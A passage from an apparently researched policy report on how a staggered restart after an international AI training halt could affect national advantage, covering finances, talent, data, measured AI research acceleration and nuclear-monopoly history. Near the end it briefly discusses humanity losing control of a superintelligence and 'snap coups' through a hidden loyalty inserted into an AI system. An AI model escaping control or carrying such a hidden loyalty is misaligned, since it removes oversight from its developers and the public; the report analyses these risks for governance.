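Revenue would rise by less than that, because prices would fall. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A lab that can't release a better model has to keep selling its old one at falling prices.

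How far prices fell would depend partly on what the agreement allowed trailing companies to do. If it banned only training at or beyond the frontier, Chinese labs could lawfully build models just short of the best American ones and sell them cheaply. A cap on the size of training runs, like the one in the MIRI draft, would protect American sales better. Customers would also have less reason to switch suppliers if nobody could offer anything new.

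Anthropic's accounts suggest it could get through a short halt. It nearly breaks even while paying for research, and it could shift much of its research compute to serving customers. But the filing lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and much of the growth so far has come in a year when Anthropic kept releasing stronger models. In a halt of several years, it would probably have to renegotiate them or find someone to rescue it.

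The large cloud companies have more financial room. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. This construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. But the cloud companies also earn money from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, and could rent out their new data centres to run existing models.

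Chinese companies have earned less and borrowed less for AI than American ones. Parekh (2026), in *'Bigger than a Breadbox' in AI*, notes that DeepSeek had reached $1 billion in revenue by September, when Anthropic was earning more than that every week. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips. That slows them in a race, but waiting would cost the Chinese government less because it would have smaller debts to cover.

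Financial pressure to restart would therefore be strongest in the US. US negotiators might insist on restarting first partly to keep American AI companies solvent, even if they thought the military or scientific advantage was small.

### Whether early sales would finance a larger lead

Once the first state resumed, its companies could sell models that nobody in the waiting states could lawfully match. They could spend the income on chips, use the chips for research and release even better models. The advantage would compound, but the effect looks modest over six months.

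If the head start brought one American lab an extra $10 billion a quarter for two quarters, the $20 billion would buy half a year of compute at Anthropic's present rate. Spending it over the following year would raise the lab's compute by 50% and, by the square-root rule, speed up its research by about 22%. Much of that gain would come after the waiting states had resumed, because the lab has to earn the money before it can order chips and find somewhere to put them.

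Investors could shorten the delay by lending against expected sales. They have already done so on a huge scale, as the spending commitments show, and a government-backed period without foreign competition would be attractive to lend against. For a head start of two or three years, such lending might matter more than any other revenue factor.

But the lab would have to expose its best models to distillation to earn the money. The extra sales would also shrink when the waiting states' companies released competing models, at least among customers who can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. The lab would still keep any chips it had already bought with the revenue.

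### Where researchers work and whether they would move

The US employs many AI researchers who grew up in China, but China was keeping or attracting a much larger share of top researchers in 2022 than in 2019. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth in 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the US, but 42% worked in the US and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% worked in the US and 11% in China.

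Leading Chinese researchers who move to American institutions tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 who were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025 it found that 87 were still at American institutions.

Resuming first could draw researchers away from a state that is still waiting. According to Wang in Freedom Frequency, Chinese researchers come to the US for higher pay, better access to compute and talented colleagues. If the US resumed first, all three attractions would grow, and ambitious researchers in China would have another reason to leave because they could not lawfully train a frontier model at home. The pull would be weaker if China resumed first, because its labs have less money and fewer chips to offer.

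Few researchers would probably move abroad during a short head start. Changing jobs across a border takes months, and someone who expects the ban at home to end in half a year may prefer to wait. The Chinese and US governments also restrict movement. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the US. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners.

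A staggered resumption would probably tighten these limits. A waiting state would fear losing the people it needed for its own restart, and the first state, afraid of hiring spies, might bar foreign researchers from the projects that attracted them. A large migration therefore seems plausible only if the head start lasted years or if researchers came to doubt that their own state would ever get its turn.

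If people did move, the effect could outlast the head start, going by the Carnegie figures, but it wouldn't all favour the state that resumed first. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning researchers among the ways China acquires American capabilities. Someone who spent the head start in an American lab and then went home would take back practical knowledge of how to train the newest models. China also trains many people who could replace those who leave. It produces more PhD graduates in science and engineering than the US does, according to Adamson and colleagues.

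### What researchers might forget

Some skills survive only through practice. Engineers who run very large training jobs learn to recognise an unstable run or a failing group of chips, and they don't write down everything they learn. During a long halt they would retire, change fields or get out of practice.

Nuclear weapons laboratories have lost expertise during a pause in production. Fogbank is a classified material in the American W76 warhead. When the government needed to make it again in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process used in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the trouble had delayed the warhead's refurbishment by about a year and cost $69 million. The gap of around two decades led to a serious but temporary setback for a state that had plenty of money and had made the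 material before.

An AI halt of a few years should do less damage. Labs would keep their code and the logs of past runs, and most of the staff could stay in related work. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a paused lab move its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. Engineers who serve a model to millions of users would stay practised at running big clusters, but not at training models on them. Labs would lose more skill under a ban on research into better algorithms, because fewer people could stay close to their old work.

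Letting one state resume first adds little to the skill loss caused by a halt. If the halt lasts three years and the head start is six months, researchers in the first state are out of practice for three years and those in the waiting states for three and a half. The first state would make the early mistakes of restarting, and the others might learn from them. Skill loss would matter more for a state that started with only a handful of experienced teams, since a few departures could leave it without anyone who had run a frontier training job.

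### Four kinds of data

Public text gives nobody much of a lead. Adamson and colleagues note that Chinese companies have the same access to public internet data as American ones. This data would keep accumulating during a halt, and every state could collect it.

Expert-made training tasks are more valuable and easier to keep private. A specialist writes a problem, such as a bug to fix in a large program, and an automatic way to check the answer. A model practises on thousands of these tasks. tilmanr and Schaeffer include tasks that Chinese labs buy among the capabilities China derives from America, so some are already sold across the border. Unless the agreement's research restrictions covered these tasks, a waiting state could keep commissioning them during the halt and the first state's head start, then use them all in its first training run. The first state would learn sooner which tasks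 help, and it could stop its suppliers from selling those abroad.

People who claim that early leaders pull away usually point to user interactions. The developer of a popular model collects more conversations and ratings, uses them to improve the model, and so attracts more users. The evidence for this is mixed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its code-suggestion model on users' choices to accept or reject suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This improvement came on a narrow task where each user's response is a clear signal.

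The gains may not carry over to general models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different amounts of data from the Arena ranking. With the most Arena data, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena roughly doubled, but its score on a broad test of knowledge didn't improve. User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training signals, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the ratings had contributed.

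A comparison of two companies is also evidence against a strong effect from user data. OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, but Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026, with 174 points against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that a lab can make up for having less user data, though it doesn't show that such data is worthless, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

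Deployment data records how AI systems do real work, including which steps an agent took, where it failed, and whether the customer kept the result. It could give a larger advantage than chat ratings because it covers long tasks whose outcomes can often be checked. During a halt, companies could still collect it from existing models, and they might collect it faster with more compute available for customers. The first state to resume would gain records of stronger models attempting harder tasks. A state that waited could not gather such records itself until it had equally good models.

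Many customers won't let a company train on their work, which limits how much of the data from their use it can train on. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab, only 2% of the compute that serves customers produces data for training. Chinese labs also get no data from people who run the labs' open-weight models on their own machines.

Deployment data also goes out of date. A record of last year's model failing at a task is not much use once the new model does the task easily. A waiting state that reached the same level a year later would need data on the tasks its own models still failed, and could begin collecting it as soon as it had customers.

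## How AI that does AI research changes the value of a head start

In Gan's model, even a large advantage in compute adds little to a lasting lead, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. That result assumes steady research speeds. If each new AI model speeds up the research behind the next one, the first state to resume would do research faster and faster during its head start, while a waiting state would still have only its old models. This acceleration is therefore the best reason to think that a short head start could matter a great deal. The evidence for it comes from formal models and measurements inside American AI companies, not from a restart after an international halt.

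### How the loop works

A lab trains a model that can do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code or watching a training run for faults. Its researchers hand that work to the model and run more experiments. They find better algorithms sooner, so the next model arrives earlier or is stronger than it would have been. That model can take on more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training jobs, analysing results and communicating them. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for all six, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main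 bottlenecks.

How strong the loop gets depends on the returns to research effort and on how much compute the experiments need.

Researchers often express the returns as r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed amount of compute. Doubling software efficiency then lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At r = 0.8, each takes 19% more time, because the easy ideas run out faster than the AI workforce grows.

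That calculation leaves out experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for test runs to finish, and the lab has a limited number of chips to run them on. Cotra (2026) uses a simple formula in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, in which research labour and experimental compute matter equally. With compute fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the algorithmic progress, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times.

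### Whether software alone could produce a surge

The best-known estimates come from Forethought. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated what would happen once AI could do all AI research, if the supply of chips stayed the same. They considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed there was a roughly 60% chance that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

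If this estimate is right, a one-year head start that included such a surge would put the first state at least three years of ordinary progress ahead. But the estimate is a judgement about uncertain inputs, and it applies only after full automation. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

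The main argument against a surge is that labs can't substitute thought for experiments, which need compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this with data on four leading labs. In one version of its model, labs can readily substitute research labour for compute. In another, which accounts for how large frontier experiments have become, they can hardly do so at all. Four labs are too few to show which version is right.

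Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly anyway. As models improve, they would speed up researchers increasingly, and this might more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. But Cotra points out that a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a lab has to keep adding research labour just to maintain it. A doubling of the pace in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of another doubling in 2027.

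### What the companies have measured

The most detailed measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

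The figure depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

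METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it had no decisive evidence of AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The result was higher than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump that left the trend unchanged, though Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at released models could have reached that conclusion.

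Part of the speed-up may have another explanation. On three of four measures, Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast for those models as for others. Labs had changed how they trained models and how much compute the models used to answer, and either change could raise scores without AI doing any research. METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to Anthropic's gains in late 2025.

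Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Because progress also comes from bigger training runs, algorithmic progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figure. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold increase in effective research labour, or about tenfold after accounting for easy ideas running out. Some Anthropic staff gave answers as high as twelvefold in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight.

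A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. In Cotra's formula, those answers imply that the agents multiply effective labour by about 1.4 to 1.7 and raise the team's output by 20% to 30%. The question was hypothetical, and some researchers may have imagined using weaker agents instead of none. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour, unless Anthropic's agents are far more useful than OpenAI's.

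In its second report in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished, without human help, the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The success rates started fairly low but rose quickly.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
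| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. They might have given agents easier work as they learned what agents do well, or harder work as the agents improved. A higher success rate also doesn't lead directly to faster progress, because if one step in a project still needs a person, the project moves at that person's pace.

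In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It also reported that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their rapid release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks. Both statements may be true, since the report covers the first of those models and AI can help with every release without much shortening the whole process. But the report is a formal risk assessment and deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

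Together, these measurements make a speed-up of 1.2 to 2 times plausible for a leading lab in late 2026. Chinese labs seem to have sped up too. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier in July, no further than earlier Chinese models had been, even though the frontier had been moving faster for months. Either Chinese labs get a similar boost from their own models or they copy quickly enough to keep up. Both would help a waiting state once it could train again.

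### A six-month head start between equals

The following calculation is this report's own. It applies Gan's equation for progress to two countries that start with equally good models and learn nothing from each other:

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

F is capability on Gan's index, which runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. K is a state's compute, and x is the share it uses for research. Setting the research elasticity, ε, to 0.5 gives the square-root rule. The term φ(F) represents recursive acceleration. Gan sets it to rise tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, so models at 1 make research ten times as fast as models at 0 do on the same chips.

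Compute doubles every six months in both countries, including the one that is waiting. A state that trains at full speed from month 0 reaches the end point in month 18.

The dates follow from simple arithmetic, because getting from 0 to 1 takes a fixed amount of research work. With ε at 0.5, research capacity doubles every 12 months. Between month s and month t, a state therefore does work in proportion to

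2^(t/12) − 2^(s/12)

The first state works from month 0 to month 18, so the amount of work needed is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83. The second state starts in month 6 and finishes in month T, where 2^(T/12) = 2^0.5 + 1.83 = 3.24. That gives T = 20.4, so the six-month head start shrinks to a 2.4-month lead at the finish.

The capability gap moves in the opposite direction.

| Month | First state's capability | Second state's capability | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
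|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.0 months |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 3.3 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.7 months |

When the first state finishes, research with its models is about three times as fast as research with the second state's models on the same chips, up from 1.3 times when the second state started. Yet the second state is then less than three months behind. Someone who tracked only the lag in months would think the danger was fading just as it became greatest. Whether the first state could do anything decisive with that advantage in so short a time is a separate question.

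The lag shrinks because the second state's compute grows while it waits. When it starts, it has twice the compute the first state had at the same stage, so its research runs 1.4 times as fast throughout. If it stopped building data centres while it waited and then resumed the same growth, it would arrive the full six months late. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the slower rate that Li measured for the year to mid-2026, the difference would be 3.1 months.

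The gap widens because of recursive acceleration. If φ stayed constant, a higher starting speed would be needed for the path to still take 18 months. The second state would again arrive 2.4 months late, but the gap would stay at 0.23 from month 6 until the first state finished. With recursive acceleration, the gap is smaller than 0.23 at first and about twice that by the end.

Slower progress makes the head start worth much less. If going from 0 to 1 took 36 months instead of 18, the second state would reach 1 only 0.9 months after the first, and it would be 0.19 behind when the first state got there.

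The same negotiated head start could also lead to very different outcomes depending on how far AI has come when the halt begins. On the 18-month path, a state needs about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1. If a halt froze both countries at 0.5, a six-month head start would let the first state reach 1 at least three months before its rival could resume.

Gan's equation doesn't cover what happens after φ reaches 1. If φ kept rising according to the equation, the first state's capability would become infinite in month 19.2, before the second state reached 1. That can't happen in reality, and diminishing returns or chip shortages would slow progress at some point. But if progress slowed only well past 1, the first state could still be pulling away when the second reached 1 two months after it. Plan A would pause frontier development at about 1, the level of top human experts,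 so the restart would fall outside the equation's range.

### A rival with a ninth of the compute

Parrack estimates that China has a ninth of the US's compute. If the second state is at the same disadvantage to the first and ε is 0.5, its research runs at a third of the first state's speed at any given level of capability.

If both states start together, the first finishes in month 18 and the second in month 32.4. If the second waits six months to start, it finishes in month 33.4. Waiting delays it by only one month because it would have done little research in the first six months, when its compute was smallest. The gap between the states when the first finishes rises only from 0.85 to 0.89.

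Going first doesn't help the weaker state much either. If the weaker state started in month 0 and the stronger state in month 6, the stronger state would arrive in month 20.4, still 12 months ahead. For the two to arrive together, the stronger state would have to wait until month 26.6 to start.

That tie is possible only if the stronger state stays idle while both countries' compute grows. If the stronger state started in month 0, the weaker one could not tie no matter how much earlier it had started, because it had too few chips in previous years. Even with an unlimited head start, it would have done only about half of the necessary work by month 18.

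The results depend a good deal on the elasticity, and nobody knows its value well. The next table shows them for elasticities of 0.25, where experiments gain less from extra compute, and 0.75, where they gain more. In each case the starting speed is adjusted so that the first state still takes 18 months.

| Research elasticity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal compute** | | | |
| Difference in arrival after a six-month head start | 3.7 months | 2.4 months | 1.5 months |
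| Gap when the second state starts | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gap when the first state finishes | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| **Second state has a ninth of the compute** | | | |
| Its arrival if both start together | Month 27.0 | Month 32.4 | Month 34.9 |
| Its arrival if it waits six months | Month 29.9 | Month 33.4 | Month 35.2 |
| Head start it would need to tie | 14 months | 27 months | 33 months |

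Starting dates matter more when AI research depends less on compute. With compute weighted at 0.25, the weaker state loses almost three months by waiting and needs just over a year's head start to tie. At 0.75, it loses under two weeks by waiting. Governments that disagree about how much AI research depends on compute will therefore disagree about how much time a state loses by waiting, even if they agree on every other number.

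### What copying would change

The calculation exaggerates the first state's advantage because it assumes no diffusion. If diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month from the day the second state resumes, which is Gan's rate, the advantage is much smaller. For two equal states, the gap when the first finishes falls from 0.48 to 0.17, and the second finishes about two and a half weeks after the first instead of ten. A state with a ninth of its rival's compute that starts at the same time finishes in month 23 instead of month 32.

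Diffusion closes the gap fastest when the gap is large, so it counteracts recursive acceleration, though not always fully. With equal compute and diffusion, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 by month 12 and then widens again, because the first state's progress in its last few months is too fast for a rival to absorb.

Gan fitted the rate to a follower that depends heavily on copying, so it may be too high for a strong rival. It could also change as AI takes over more research. Theft, for instance, would become more valuable, at least to a state with enough chips to run many copies of the stolen model, because those copies could do the same research they do for the model's owner.

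A waiting state might also use its existing models for research during the head start. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that labs can readily redirect compute. After security restrictions on its newest models, the Astra class, the compute it allocated to them in the training runs it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A ban on frontier training would leave a waiting state with many idle chips. Its labs could use those chips to test ideas for their first training run after the ban, unless the agreement also restricted research on smaller models.

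## Whether a temporary lead can become lasting power

A head start could give the first state a wide lead in capability for only a few months, in which case its value would depend on what that state could do before the gap closed. The evidence is mostly historical, mainly from the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Gan's model helps answer parts of the question, and much of the rest is argument about AI that nobody has built.

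### What makes a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition, as quoted in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, is a level of technology and other advantages sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Here, a decisive lead means something slightly weaker, a lead that lets its holder impose terms on rivals or shut them out.

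After a staggered resumption, the first state might demand that a waiting state never resume frontier training, or resume only under the first state's inspectors. The first state's lead is decisive if the waiting state can't refuse, or if refusing makes no difference.

A commercial lead doesn't meet that test. American companies have better models than Chinese companies and earn far more from them, but Chinese labs continue to train models. An ordinary military edge doesn't meet it either. It improves the odds of winning a battle and increases the losses a rival would suffer by resisting, but the US has had one over China for decades and hasn't been able to make China give up a weapons programme.

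The level of technology needed to dominate the world also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require more than the power to destroy, because the holder may itself need to be safe from attack.

Being ahead isn't decisive on its own. Gan considers a follower that trains in secret while the leader observes a 36-month halt. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the end point first, 3.6 months after restarting, because the follower has little research capacity of its own and, once ahead, nobody to copy. If the follower could do research at a third of the leader's pace, which is more realistic for China, it would finish in about month 34 by the same equation, before the leader restarted.

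For two equal states, Gan has to assume how much secret progress would be decisive, and tries values from none to all 18 months of a full-speed run. Most of the capability gain comes in the last six months of that run. Nobody knows how far into the run a lead would become decisive, or whether it would at all.

### The argument that being first is decisive

In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this view the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage grows. The leader's AI then designs new weapons and operates them on a large scale. At some point the leader can easily disable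 its rivals' defences, and it uses or threatens to use this power to stop every other AI programme. Some supporters hope a group of democracies would use the lead for diplomatic pressure instead.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The capability gap becomes large.
2. The first state can turn the gap into power before it closes.
3. Rivals can't block this.
4. The first state keeps control of its own AI.

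All four have to be true. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only a 24% chance.

### How large the gap would have to be

Bostrom expected the answer to depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the transition took days, one project would almost certainly complete it before any other began. If it took decades, several projects would probably stay close together. If it took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible. Gan's 18-month path falls in this range, so even Bostrom's original account doesn't predict that a six-month head start would be decisive.

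The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a similar view in a comment on *Superintelligence 7*, a post by KatjaGrace (2014) for an online reading group. He agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget, the example under discussion, would have only a modest share of world output even if its productivity rose ten-thousandfold.

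A lead that would be useless to a start-up might be enough for a great power, because a state starts from a much stronger position. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a fourfold increase would take it past the rest of the world combined. It also has an army and a tax system.

The main objection to the idea that a temporary lead can become lasting power is that rivals keep learning from the leader. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They also doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended research that a runaway gap would depend on. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

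Agents are improving fast, as supporters of the premise can point out and Kapoor and colleagues accept. But by Gan's equation, copying would remove most of the gap between two equal states even with strong recursive acceleration. A large gap therefore seems to require both fast acceleration and a first state that can stop others from copying its models and methods.

### How quickly capability becomes power

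If a new model is better at finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drones, Anthropic expects the government that controls it to have it in the field "in weeks, not years". Cyber operations are the most convincing example. With early access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker with sole access could have used the model to find such bugs and break into systems.

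Still, part of this advantage spreads to rival states automatically. Firefox is free to download everywhere, so its security fixes also protect users in China. If the first state left the flaws unfixed to use them in attacks, its own citizens would be exposed to them.

Most other forms of power take longer. A better missile needs a factory, test flights and trained crews. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes endanger people. With Bommasani, they now say that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such delays as permanent, and want to know how testing could safely go faster.

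In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, not by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. Ding calls this "diffusion", but "adoption" avoids confusion with what a follower learns from a leader.

In two of Ding's cases, a country led in certain industries but did not become the leading economy. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But Japan was slower to use computers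 in the rest of its economy, and it never overtook the US.

These shifts took decades, so a six-month head start would make little difference to them. A halt might even help a waiting state that was good at adopting AI. Existing models would stay legal, and a government that used the time to put them to work in factories and ministries might gain more than the first state to resume training gained from a better model that few people had learned to use.

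Ding's cases may be a poor guide to advanced AI, because people had to learn to use the earlier technologies. An AI that can take over a job as the job is now done might spread much faster, and one that breaks into an enemy's networks doesn't have to spread through the economy. Slow adoption therefore seems a strong reason to doubt that a lead would bring quick economic dominance, but only a weak reason to doubt that it would bring a sudden advantage in cyber operations.

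Anthropic accepts part of Ding's point. It names domestic adoption as one of four fronts of the competition, along with model intelligence, global distribution and political resilience, and says China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster. It also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It hopes a lead of 12 to 24 months would bring leverage over Beijing on safety and trade, and time for democracies to set rules for AI. This is a much smaller claim than Bostrom's, and a lead could bring these benefits without being decisive.

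A country can also gain power just by running more AI. Parrack points out that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the US could still deploy about nine times as much AI as China, enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. But this advantage comes from chips, so the US would have most of it whether or not it resumed training first.

### Whether rivals could block it

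China and Russia have nuclear weapons, which is the best reason to doubt that anyone could impose terms on them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI won't change this. To escape retaliation, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Either would have to work the first time, and the leading state couldn't test it under real conditions.

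The rival could meanwhile make both harder by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting their controls from outside networks and finding other ways of delivering warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that superhuman AI could disable a rival's command systems or make missile defence work. Nobody can rule this out if the lead is equivalent to decades of ordinary research. Fearon's argument is much stronger if the lead is only a few months, because a president would have to risk losing several cities if an untested system failed, knowing that the advantage might soon be gone anyway.

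Nuclear weapons protect a rival less well against exclusion. The rival can't use them to force the first state to sell its best models, or to stop third countries from choosing those models for their hospitals and armies. The first state could therefore probably shut its rivals out of some markets. But those rivals could still train their own models later, so the exclusion would need to last far longer than the head start to give the first state lasting power.

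Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the facts. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders will act on what they expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes this a central criticism of the race framing, arguing that a government might attack first if it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. The critics therefore consider the winner-takes-all claim dangerous whether or not it is true.

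### Who would control the winning AI

The dominance doctrine assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect equally fast and powerful AI but think humanity will lose control of it. If those supporters are right, the first state to build a superintelligence would lose control of it rather than gain lasting power. Both sides agree that nobody could regain control of a superintelligence with incompatible goals, so they disagree mainly about whether researchers will find a reliable method of control in time.

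One reply is that a lead makes control more likely. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. A lab with a year's lead has time to stop and check its work.

The first state to resume training can't use the months it spends testing its models to extend its lead. If it had a six-month head start and spent four months on testing, it would have two left for extending its lead. The more time it spent on testing, the less likely its lead would be to become decisive.

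Control also raises the question of who in the first state would hold the power. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence takes over the government. An engineer or a hacker might insert a hidden loyalty into the system during development. Even a democracy that won the race might then cease to be one, and its citizens could have no control over its decisive lead.

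### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made. That lead was far more complete than any country or company has had in AI.

Forecasts of how long the American atomic monopoly would last varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, told the Secretary of War in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years, which was nearly right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected it to take up to 20 years. He was counting partly on American and British control of the world's known high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and its own territory.

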